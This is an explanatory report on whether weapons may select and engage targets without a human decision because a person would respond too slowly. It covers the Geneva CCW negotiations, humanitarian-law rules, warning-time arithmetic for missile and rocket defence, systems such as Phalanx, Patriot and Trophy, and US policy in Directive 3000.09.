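# Speed as a reason for letting weapons act without a human decision, and what states say about it

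## What is being argued about, and where?

The speed argument is the claim that a weapon may select and engage targets by itself because a human response would come too late. It is part of a wider debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which governments have held in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. The argument is usually applied to missile defence, where armed forces already use weapons that can fire without human approval.

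Suppose a warship's radar picks up a missile flying low and fast towards the ship. Using illustrative figures, the ship can still stop the missile during the next eight seconds, but a trained sailor needs twelve to notice it, work out that it is hostile, decide and press a button. If a sailor has to approve the shot, it comes four seconds late, and the missile hits the ship unless something else stops it. So the crew switches the ship's gun to automatic beforehand, and the gun then finds the missile, aims and fires by itself. The US Navy's Phalanx is a well-known example of such a gun.

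### What makes the gun autonomous

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a negotiating draft dated 18 December 2025, gives the working definition used in Geneva. A LAWS is a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. It does not need aims of its own, as the everyday sense of "autonomous" might suggest. The ship's gun does all three tasks: it recognises a radar echo as the sort of thing it should hit (identifying), picks that object as the one to shoot at (selecting), and uses force against it (engaging).

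The draft definition rules out some arguments for exempting a weapon. A weapon still meets the definition if a person has set the parameters of its targets, as when a sailor sets a ship's gun in advance to fire only at fast objects approaching the ship. Despite the word "lethal", the draft also covers weapons used to damage objects without killing anyone, such as a gun that only destroys missiles. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' closing session on 4 September 2026, the Chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with both a manual and an automatic setting counts because it can fire on its own.

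A draft of May 2025 left the word "identify" out of the definition. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society record of an online meeting that month, describes the disagreement over restoring it. The United States argued that close-in weapons, the short-range guns that protect ships, can generally identify a target, as can loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. An old contact mine cannot, because it explodes when anything touches it. Austria replied that adding the word would leave only one of the five loitering munitions in the Chair's background paper inside the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) added that identification and selection usually happen in a single process. The word was back in the definition by December. It makes little difference to the ship example, since the United States itself counted close-in guns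 among the weapons that identify their targets.

Another disputed question is whether the definition should cover weapons already in service. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing to UN member states by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, lists existing defensive systems among the controversial points. The December draft left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. If states exempted missile-defence guns from any new rules, the owners of those guns would have one less reason to resist a general requirement that a person decide on each shot.

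### Where the person comes in

A person can have a hold on the ship's gun in several ways, and speed affects each of them differently.

The eight seconds are too short for direct control, in which a sailor looks at the track and approves the shot, or steers the weapon onto the target.

In supervised operation, the gun fires by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The sailor no longer has to act to keep the ship safe, but still needs time to prevent a mistake. Varella quotes Human Rights Watch as saying at the May 2025 meeting that how meaningful a kill switch is "depends on how much time the operator has to intervene."

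With control set in advance, people fix the types of target, the area, the length of time and perhaps the number of shots before the missile appears, and the gun then works within those limits. The December draft includes a similar list among its measures for controlling a weapon's effects. A short warning time is no obstacle, because nobody has to do anything during it. The difficulty is instead how far ahead people may set the limits and how much can change in the meantime. In den Bosch put the extreme case to the UN meeting by asking whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened. The Chair answered "Probably not", then raised the harder question of where to draw the line.

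A crew can combine these arrangements. It might set limits in the morning, let the gun fire automatically while a sailor watches, and go back to approving each shot when friendly aircraft are nearby. Whether "a human is in control" of such a gun therefore depends on which kind of control is meant, and at what time.

Control also differs from judgement, though people often pair the two words. Human judgement is a person's decision about whether, when and how to use force. Control is the power people have over the weapon and its effects. A captain who switches the gun to automatic because hostile aircraft are approaching has made a judgement about force without controlling any particular shot. A tired sailor who presses "approve" at every prompt has physical control of the weapon but may be exercising very little judgement.

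States draw the line between control and judgement in different places, and the difference matters for speed. At the May 2025 meeting, South Africa tied control to the direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and judgement to the higher decision about when, how and under what conditions to use it. Australia also distinguished the two, but counted testing, design and the setting of parameters as control. The ship's gun on automatic could therefore meet Australia's idea of control before the ship leaves port, while meeting South Africa's would be much harder.

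The Chair's drafts cover both ideas with one phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning human involvement whose form and timing vary with the weapon, the target and the setting. The phrase leaves open whether a person must act during an attack. In den Bosch asked delegations in May 2025 whether direct control or oversight is always necessary during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and more indirectly. Speed is one argument for accepting earlier control. A government might also want a weapon to act alone because an enemy can jam the radio link to its operator, even in a slow attack.

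### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. It has a short framework convention and, so far, five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. The CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to in den Bosch's remarks to the UN meeting. Those powers' membership is a large part of its appeal as a forum, because several other weapons treaties lack them.

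*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that placing the subject in the CCW made it mainly a question of humanitarian law. Concerns about human rights and ethics had first drawn international attention to it, and campaigners still press them, but delegates in Geneva have spent more of their time on whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law.

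The parties first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party to the treaty, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend as observers.

The GGE decides by consensus, which in practice means that a single state can hold up a report, a mandate or one sentence of a draft by objecting to it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview of the group's history, reports that delegations in 2021 considered proposals for a binding treaty, a political declaration, clarification of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. After three sessions they could not agree even on how to describe their own discussions. Deadlock favours states that want no new law, since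 they already have what they want when nothing passes.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026, 66 of the treaty's 128 parties, just over half, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. In November the parties nonetheless failed to open treaty negotiations because the United States and Russia, among others, were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

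In den Bosch has defended the consensus rule, preferring a slower agreement that includes everyone to a quick one with little support among militarily important states. This view has some merit, because a limit on missile-defence guns that bound only countries without any would change little at sea. But the rule also lets the owners of the fastest weapons veto the wording that would govern them. Agreed language from Geneva is therefore much better evidence of what no government was willing to block than of what most governments think.

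The group's main product, the "rolling text", came from a 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In den Bosch offered a first draft at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it as delegations argued, hence the name. The work took 30 days of formal meetings over three years, by the Chair's account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The group had adopted the final version, as part of its report, on 4 September. Austria complained at the same preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes. So the consensus rule affects a text's wording as well as whether it is adopted, which matters when reading these drafts for a position on speed.

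### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight once an armed conflict has begun. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate, and the December 2025 draft names them without defining them.

*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

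The missile heading for the ship is among the easiest cases for distinction. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles with tanks, military radars and warships as military objectives "by nature". Such objects are much less likely to have become protected civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon still following instructions from when the bus carried soldiers could hit it unlawfully. The location also makes the missile case easier. Ireland suggested at the May 2025 meeting that systems on the open sea, where there are few civilians, might need less direct control than systems in towns.

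Human Rights Watch argued at that meeting that proportionality requires the person using the weapon to weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of a specific attack, in conditions that may be changing quickly. If that is right, control set in advance raises a legal problem that a gun's speed and accuracy do not solve.

### Three claims that run together

People who appeal to speed often treat three claims as one: that a machine is faster than a person, that a person cannot act in time, and that the machine may therefore act alone.

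Few dispute that machines are faster than people at detecting a radar track and aiming a gun, but this doesn't show that a person is too slow. Whether a person can act in time depends on how long they need and how long the situation allows, not on how fast the machine is. For example, the software in a loitering munition above a parked radar truck might recognise the truck in a fraction of a second, while an operator takes a minute. If the truck will be there all afternoon, the operator still has plenty of time.

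The ship's crew did not choose the missile's speed, but armed forces can also shorten the time available through their own choices. UNIDIR's primer warned in 2017 that they would have incentives to shorten the time between decision and action, with the danger of a "flash war". If a force speeds up its own attacks until no person can follow them, it is very doubtful that it can then cite lack of time as a reason for letting weapons act without a human decision.

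The claim that the machine may act alone is about what is permitted, and measurements of time cannot establish it by themselves. It also requires that the crew has no adequate alternative, such as a decoy or an earlier human decision; that the gun can reliably tell a missile from an airliner; and that people can make the judgements the law requires before the attack arrives. "Alone" is also ambiguous. It may mean without direct human control at the moment of firing, which is how the ship's gun works, or without any human judgement about that use of force, which the ship example does not support.

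Human slowness can also be a reason to limit the speed of operations. At the May 2025 meeting, the Interagency Institute warned that human control is meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits, and that beyond those limits accountability, judgement and legal compliance may fail. Someone who takes this view can agree that the sailor is too slow and still conclude that armed forces should keep the tempo down wherever they have the choice. The two sides disagree about the steps between the claims, which the rest of the text tests, starting with how much time is available.

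## Why can a person be too slow, and what does the machine do instead?

A defender has from the moment a threat is detected until the last moment a weapon can still stop it. In that time, a person must recognise the threat, decide and act. Geometry and speed give a fairly good estimate of the time available. The time a person needs is harder to estimate, and most of the figures cited in public debate describe machines.

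### How long the defender has

For a missile flying straight at a ship:

time available = (detection distance − last intercept distance) ÷ closing speed − the weapon's own delay

The last intercept distance is the shortest distance from the ship at which hitting the missile still helps. A missile that breaks up just off the bow can still hit the ship with metal and burning fuel, so the weapon has to stop it farther out. The closing speed is the missile's speed relative to the ship, which is roughly the missile's own speed because ships are slow. The weapon's own delay is the seconds its radar and computer need to form a track and its gun or launcher needs to turn and fire.

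Detection distance often matters most. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. From a height h the horizon lies roughly √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. Radar engineers increase R by a third, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. With heights in metres, this works out at about 4.12√h kilometres. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the two distances add up:

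radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

A radar antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 28 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds. The missile crosses the last 2 km, where a short-range gun can fire at it, in 6.7 seconds at the lower speed and 2.2 seconds at the higher.

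These are times to impact, and the time available is shorter. Suppose the gun must hit the missile at least 500 metres out, a distance chosen only for illustration, and the weapon needs six seconds between detection and firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports a response time of roughly six seconds for several short-range weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the British Rapier missile.

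| Distance at which the ship detects the missile | Time available at 300 m/s | Time available at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km (the horizon) | 84 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 10 km | 26 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4.7 km | 8 seconds | none |

The eight seconds in the bottom row match the earlier warship example, in which the sailor needed twelve. At 900 metres per second in the same row, the missile passes the 500-metre mark before the weapon is ready, so even a fully automatic gun fires too late. The figures are rough. Accounting for the time a person can spend studying the screen during the six seconds would raise them slightly, and accounting for the second or so the shells take to reach the missile would lower them slightly.

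A single anti-ship missile flying below the speed of sound and detected at the horizon leaves well over a minute to respond, which is enough for a trained person to look at the track and approve a shot. The argument that these missiles are too fast for people therefore applies only when the missile is faster, is detected late, or is one of several arriving at once.

Waves clutter the radar picture close to the surface, and a coastline can hide a launch until the missile is near. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. Bode and Watts say Phalanx was developed during the period of concern among navies that followed.

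The gun has only 6.7 or 2.2 seconds to shoot, but the crew may have had longer to decide. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on Phalanx, describes the gun as an inner layer of defence against threats that have already got through the fleet's other defences. The crew may therefore have been watching the missile, and shooting at it with longer-range weapons, well before the gun opens fire. An officer who decided at 20 km that the track was hostile has already made the decision about that target and left only the moment of firing to the machine.

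Defenders can also gain time by placing their radar higher. Raising the antenna from 20 to 40 metres moves the horizon from 28 to 35 km, which adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile and less than nine against the faster one. A radar in an aircraft at 1,000 metres could in principle detect the slower missile, which flies at 300 metres per second, at about 140 km, nearly eight minutes before it hits. No navy can count on having an aircraft overhead during every attack. Still, the time available depends partly on which sensors a force has bought and where it has put them, and it is fair to ask a state that pleads lack of time about both.

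Warning times vary more on land. A mortar round climbs high and comes down steeply. Without air resistance, a round fired at 200 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees would stay in the air for 35 seconds and land 3.5 km away. A radar that detects it early can predict where it will land perhaps 20 or 25 seconds before impact. The round is also easy to recognise, because hardly anything else in the sky follows that path. A person would mostly need the time to check that no friendly helicopter is in the line of fire.

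A rocket travelling at 200 metres per second hits a tank 100 metres away in half a second, which leaves a person almost no time to react. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites a US congressional research report's estimate that a vehicle protection system reacting in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. By the same estimate, a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched within ten metres. The distances do not shrink in proportion to the reaction times, so the estimate must also depend on other factors and is best read as an order of magnitude.

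### How long a person needs

The fastest a person can react to anything is about 300 milliseconds. In laboratory tests, someone who only has to press a button when a light appears usually takes around a quarter of a second. A driver braking for an unexpected obstacle typically takes between one and two seconds, even on a familiar road with only one pedal to press.

An officer at a radar screen has a different kind of task, which is to work out what a moving symbol with a given height, speed and course stands for. If it could be an airliner off its route or a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, the officer may want to see whether it climbs or descends, compare it with the flight schedule, call it and wait for a reply. Faster reflexes would hardly help, because some of the evidence does not yet exist when the symbol first appears and the officer has to wait for it.

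The public literature on these weapons contains few measured times for this kind of recognition. Bode and Watts use the machine's response time as a proxy for human control. They ask how anyone could meaningfully deliberate, and if necessary abort, within the six seconds that many short-range systems take from detection to engagement. For the S-400, a long-range Russian system, they give nine to ten seconds. But these figures show how soon a machine can fire, and the crew can make it wait longer. If the missile is a minute and a half away, the weapon can wait for approval for most of that time. Their objection applies once the crew has switched the weapon to automatic, because it then no longer waits.

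Some descriptions exaggerate the machine's speed too. UNIDIR writes of a need for systems that react in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but the response times on record are several seconds for air defence and, according to SIPRI, less than a millisecond for one German vehicle protection system. Speed is a military advantage that governments use to justify more autonomy. It is not itself a feature of autonomy, as UNIDIR rightly says.

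A reasonable guess is that a well-prepared person needs several seconds to judge a clear track and up to a few minutes to judge an ambiguous one. The speed argument clearly holds for the tank, because half a second is too short for anything beyond a reflex. For the ship, it depends on the missile, since the same crew may have ample time against some and none against others.

Preparation shortens the time a crew needs to decide. A crew that expects an attack from one direction, and knows that no airliners are due, has fewer possibilities to rule out. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency writes that machines are usually better suited to decisions needed within fractions of a second. But he describes the lack of time as an old military problem. Armed forces have often had too little time to analyse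 a situation during combat, and they make up for it beforehand with doctrine, training and rules of engagement. In his view, a more complex weapon calls for more of this preparation.

A saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together, can leave a person too little time to decide on each one, even if none of them is especially fast. Suppose eight missiles approach a ship together, and an officer has 30 seconds to approve shots and needs 10 seconds for each decision. Deciding on all eight would take 80 seconds, so the officer approves shots at three, and the other five get through without anyone having decided about them.

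More people would help somewhat. Two officers could clear six missiles and three could clear nine, if they divided up the tracks without confusion. One officer could also treat the eight missiles as a single raid and approve all the shots at once. That would save 70 seconds, but the officer would no longer judge each target separately, which was the reason for involving a person. Even these measures become inadequate with larger numbers of targets. SIPRI cites reports that the S-400 can engage more than 36 targets at once, and at ten seconds each a single operator would need over six minutes to approve them. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk to the Geneva delegates by a Washington think tank, says that the volume of an attack, as well as its speed, would overwhelm human operators.

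An automatic weapon also has to deal with targets in turn. A Phalanx mounting has a single gun, which can point in only one direction at a time. The U.S. Navy lists its capacity as 1,550 rounds and its firing rate against missiles as 4,500 rounds a minute, so it can fire for about 21 seconds before someone has to reload it. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, told the ICRC meeting that a saturation raid also degrades automatic missile defences. Automation removes the delay of waiting for an officer to decide, but the attacker can respond by sending more missiles.

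### One engagement by Phalanx

An engagement begins before there is a target, when the crew switches the gun to automatic with its limits already set. The engagement then follows these steps.

General Dynamics, which makes the gun, lists two radars in its brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024). The search radar scans the surroundings and picks out moving objects from the radar echoes of the sea.

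The computer works out an object's course and speed from successive echoes. According to SIPRI, it then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit. The crew can adjust both limits by hand.

**Track.** The second radar follows the chosen object more precisely. The computer predicts where the missile will be when the shells reach it and points the barrels there, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second moves 300 metres for each second the shells are in the air.

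**Fire.** At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun puts 75 shells into the missile's path every second.

The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the missile. The computer measures how far off the shells are and corrects the aim while the gun is still firing. A human gunner can do something similar by watching tracer rounds, but not several times in the two seconds available against a fast missile.

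The computer uses the radar track to assess whether the missile is still a threat. If it is not, the gun stops firing and the search continues. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older description, lists this assessment and the cease-fire among the functions the gun performs automatically. When several missiles are in the air, close-in weapons generally fire first at the one that would hit soonest.

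The threat test does not check the object's type, its nationality or the intentions of whoever launched it, so a friendly jet flying straight at the ship at the right speed would count as a threat. Many larger air defence systems have an "identification, friend or foe" device, which sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer. SIPRI notes that such devices are uncommon on close-in weapons. These devices can also identify only friends, since an aircraft that does not answer may be hostile or civilian, or may have a broken transponder.

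The machine therefore applies a much simpler test than the officer would, rather than making the same judgement faster. People have decided in advance that this test is good enough for that place and time. That decision is sensible far out at sea in wartime, with no airliners about, because very little other than a weapon flies fast and low at a warship. The same decision would be reckless near a busy airport. Accidents with other air defence systems, discussed under supervision, show that people do get this decision wrong.

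A weapon can aim automatically while a person still chooses the target. Bode and Watts describe the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight from the Second World War, which corrected for the distance an aircraft would travel while the shells were in flight. The gunner still chose the aircraft and kept it in the sights. Phalanx has moved partly back towards this arrangement. RTX, which makes the complete system, says in *Last line of defense* that the Block 1B version adds control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. The US Navy's fact file links the new camera system to small boats, helicopters and unmanned aircraft, which are generally slower than missiles and easier to mistake for something harmless.

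The Navy and General Dynamics call Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can carry out the whole sequence by itself. This claim seems to be mainly about how its parts are arranged. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an entry on a naval reference site, notes that Phalanx has all these functions in one mounting, while many rival weapons spread them over separate units. The ICRC's report lists Dutch, Russian and Chinese ship guns that also select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on.

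### What people set, watch and can stop

Most air defence systems offer a choice between direct control, which engineers call "human in the loop", and supervised operation, or "human on the loop". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that these terms describe the relationship between person and machine, not how intelligent the machine is. Even a machine as simple as a toaster can work without supervision.

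Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so outsiders know more about which modes exist than about which ones crews use. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run on automatic under supervision, because they are the last line of defence. Lord Astor, answering for the British defence ministry in 2014, told Parliament that with defensive systems such as Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release" (quoted in Bode and Watts). This could mean that someone approves every burst, or only that someone decides to switch the gun to automatic. The difference matters a lot for the speed argument, because a gun that needs approval for every burst still has to wait for a person.

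Aegis connects a warship's main radar, computers and missiles, and crews can use it for attack as well as defence. SIPRI reports that navies reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. On the same ship, a person may therefore approve shots at distant aircraft while the system fires at low-flying cruise missiles without approval.

Patriot is an American land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In some descriptions collected by Bode and Watts, it leaves only the final launch decision to a person. In others, it can use force with little or no direct oversight. Both can be right because Patriot has more than one mode. The case for the automatic mode is largely about ballistic missiles. John Hawley, a specialist on Patriot's operators, considers these engagements too complex and too short for anyone to take part in directly.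 According to SIPRI, the choice of mode depends on the type of threat, how imminent it is and the wider circumstances.

*Counter-rocket guns* are land versions of the Phalanx gun that protect bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The US military identified the need for them in Iraq in 2004. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the ICRC meeting that a commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it while it runs and can switch it off at any time. He said its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out "engagement zones" within which the gun may fire. Shells that miss destroy themselves because they might otherwise fall on someone. SIPRI adds that the land version engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also fire at fast boats. It attributes this difference to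 the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

Hall called this system "semi-autonomous". Scharre and Horowitz use that word for a machine that stops and waits for a person before it continues, which the gun does not do once it is on. The gun would very probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) under the draft definition in Geneva.

*Iron Dome*, an Israeli system, fires interceptor missiles at rockets and shells, and protects a much larger area than a ship's gun does. Its most important calculation is where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for empty ground, the system can let it fall. This saves interceptors and makes the system harder to saturate, because only a few rockets in an inaccurate barrage of twenty may need intercepting. People decide in advance which areas are worth defending. As with Patriot, SIPRI says the mode depends on the threat and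 the circumstances. A rocket with a long flight leaves more time for human approval than one fired at a tank from the next street.

*Vehicle protection systems* are the extreme case. SIPRI found 17 models that destroy or deflect incoming projectiles, and all of them can run the entire sequence without a person. According to SIPRI, there is too little time for anyone to authorise or supervise a shot. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but only between attacks. Trophy, an Israeli example, uses radar to detect projectiles and fires a burst of small metal balls at any that its computer predicts will hit the vehicle. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that crews normally leave it on for a whole operation, such as a journey.

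The crew's main decision is therefore whether to switch the system on, and they have to consider at that point who might be standing nearby. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, and SIPRI reports that the danger to civilians and friendly soldiers was one reason the United States hesitated to buy them. An unmanned vehicle has no crew to operate the switch, and published details suggest that Trophy shuts itself down on such a vehicle if the radio link to the operator fails.

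Across these systems, people set much the same things: the kinds of target, the speeds or predicted impact points that count as a threat, the zones in which the weapon may fire, and when it is on. The systems differ in how long those settings stand without another decision. Hall said it is a limited time for a counter-rocket gun. For Trophy, it may be a whole journey. According to the CNAS talk, most of these weapons sit on a base, or on a ship or vehicle with people aboard, so as a last resort an operator whose commands no longer work can walk over and physically disable the weapon.

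The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises the SIPRI study, says that supervised defensive systems are intended to fire by themselves only when people would have too little time to respond. The automatic mode does not enforce this limit. Phalanx applies the same threat test to a missile two seconds from the ship and to one a minute away, without checking whether an officer would have time to decide. The crew is responsible for keeping automatic fire for urgent cases.

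### How many states have them

Scharre and Horowitz found in February 2015 that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes, for attacks too sudden for a human response. The same number appears in the CNAS talk of April 2015 and in the ICRC's 2016 report, but these are not independent confirmations, because Scharre worked for CNAS and the ICRC cites his paper with Horowitz. A very different count is also in circulation.

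In November 2017, SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. The total is about three times that of a count made less than three years earlier because SIPRI included a broader class of systems, labelled "automatic" or "semi-automatic" on its map. Some of the 89 countries may therefore own only systems that need a person to approve each launch. The oldest model still in use dates from 1957. Only ten countries had developed or bought vehicles equipped with protection systems.

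In 2021, Bode and Watts repeated the figure of 89 and added that at least 60 states had operated the 28 systems in their catalogue, which is a selection of well-known models rather than a complete list.

The speed argument concerns weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. The best public count of states with such weapons is still "at least 30", from early 2015, and the true number is probably higher by now. None of the counts includes how often crews actually switch to automatic.

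## What does the United States claim about existing defensive systems?

The United States' standard examples in Geneva are three of its own systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Its working paper of 28 August 2018, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, has a single paragraph about them, which American diplomats repeated almost word for word in 2024. Much of the rest of the paper is an argument against making "human control" the test for autonomous weapons.

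### One paragraph, three claims

The United States argues that in some cases "less human involvement might be more appropriate". It gives the three systems as examples because their autonomous functions help to target incoming missiles and other projectiles. It says the machine can hit these with "much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner could achieve manually". As engineers improve autonomous functions, it expects that "more situations will likely arise" in which they are more appropriate than manual control.

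The factual claim, about speed and accuracy, is almost certainly true, although the United States gave no data or reference for it. A gun that corrects its own aim while firing has an obvious advantage over a gunner who aims by hand, but few people want to go back to manual aiming. The current dispute is over whether an officer should approve a shot that the machine then aims, and the paper doesn't say how much time is available or how much the officer would need. "Accuracy" here also means hitting the object, which is different from identifying it correctly.

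The claim about what is appropriate is a judgement based on a test used throughout the paper, which is whether force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators. For example, a captain wants to destroy the missile and nothing else. If the automatic gun does this more reliably than a gunner, removing the gunner brings the result closer to what the captain wanted. The United States therefore treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the right amount of human judgement can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

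This is a reasonable case for the ship's gun, provided that the captain's intention still fits the facts when the gun fires. The United States concedes that it may not, since even a hit on the authorised target could count as "unintended" if the parties agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised the attack. In the same paper, it mentions accidental shoot-downs of friendly aircraft by Patriot, one of its three examples. It says that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent them. Even on that account, Patriot's speed and accuracy did not ensure that it carried out anyone's intention.

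The forecast has the least support. The paper provides no trend and no list of situations that might come to qualify. Engineering will probably improve, but the forecast depends on machines becoming more effective, not on attacks becoming faster. A weapon that hunts parked trucks could therefore qualify once it recognised trucks better than people do, even if the operator had hours to decide. This makes the American position broader than the speed argument, and a government can accept automatic fire against a missile without accepting the forecast.

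Small drones are the most plausible new case. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo of 5 November in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructs officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and calls small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time". Because the memo is about buying and approving equipment more quickly, it is only weak evidence that machines should choose what to shoot at, though it is good evidence that demand for such defences is growing.

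### Judgement without control

The paper argues that an operator who has full control of a weapon, but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends, exercises little judgement, if any. According to the United States, automation can also help operators by taking over routine tasks, which leaves them more time to understand the wider situation.

In *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article on American positions in Geneva, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani discuss a reported case of humans merely pressing the button. They write that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom the Lavender system had marked as a target, and that their approval was frequently a rubber stamp. Mako and Al-Thani count this against the United States as well, because "appropriate" judgement could decay in the same way when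 a machine produces thousands of targets.

The example shows that an officer can approve without exercising judgement, but removing the button would not necessarily add any. A force could instead send its officers fewer prompts or assign more officers to handle them. If it automates the decision, judgement improves only if someone uses the time saved to think about the use of force, and the paper says only that this could happen.

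Its other example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The system shows that a machine can serve a pilot's intentions by overriding the pilot's actions. The example works well because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. The intention is also fairly clear when a gun fires at a missile seconds from a warship, but much less so when a weapon selects among vehicles on a road, because the commander's wishes may depend on who is in each one.

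The United States argued against building rules around "human control" because delegations understood the phrase in different ways. It also said that past weapons treaties contain no general standard for control systems, since their purpose is to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions. Control can help secure these, it said, but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

The paper adds that autonomous functions can increase people's control over force. It gives four examples, none of which depends on people being too slow to respond. With Hellfire and Javelin missiles, a person identifies the target and the missile homes in on it. The HARM missile, which attacks radars, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which attacks armoured vehicles, search for a category of target that people have programmed into them. The United States denies that either arrangement delegates a decision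 to the machine. That is clearly right for Hellfire. With the SMArt 155, people choose the kind of vehicle and the area, but the shell determines which vehicle it hits, so people have left something to the machine, whether or not it is called a decision.

The United States holds that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that commanders must make the legal judgements about distinction and proportionality themselves. The weapon need not be able to make them. People therefore remain responsible even when a weapon acts too fast for a human decision, but they must exercise their judgement before the attack.

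### Which weapons escape senior review

The domestic rules behind these arguments are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version requires a person to approve every shot, though people sometimes read the phrase that way. According to the 2018 paper, the department deliberately chose to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions".

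An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Under the 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgement, takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target, and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended.

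The speed argument appears in an exemption from this review. The 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that select and engage equipment "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2012 text uses nearly the same phrase in a narrower exemption.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon defends | Bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft with people in them | The same, and also unmanned vehicles and vessels |
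| Where the weapon is | On board, when it defends a ship, vehicle or aircraft | On board, or elsewhere on a network |
| What it may select | Targets other than humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same, but no such condition when it defends unmanned vehicles or vessels |

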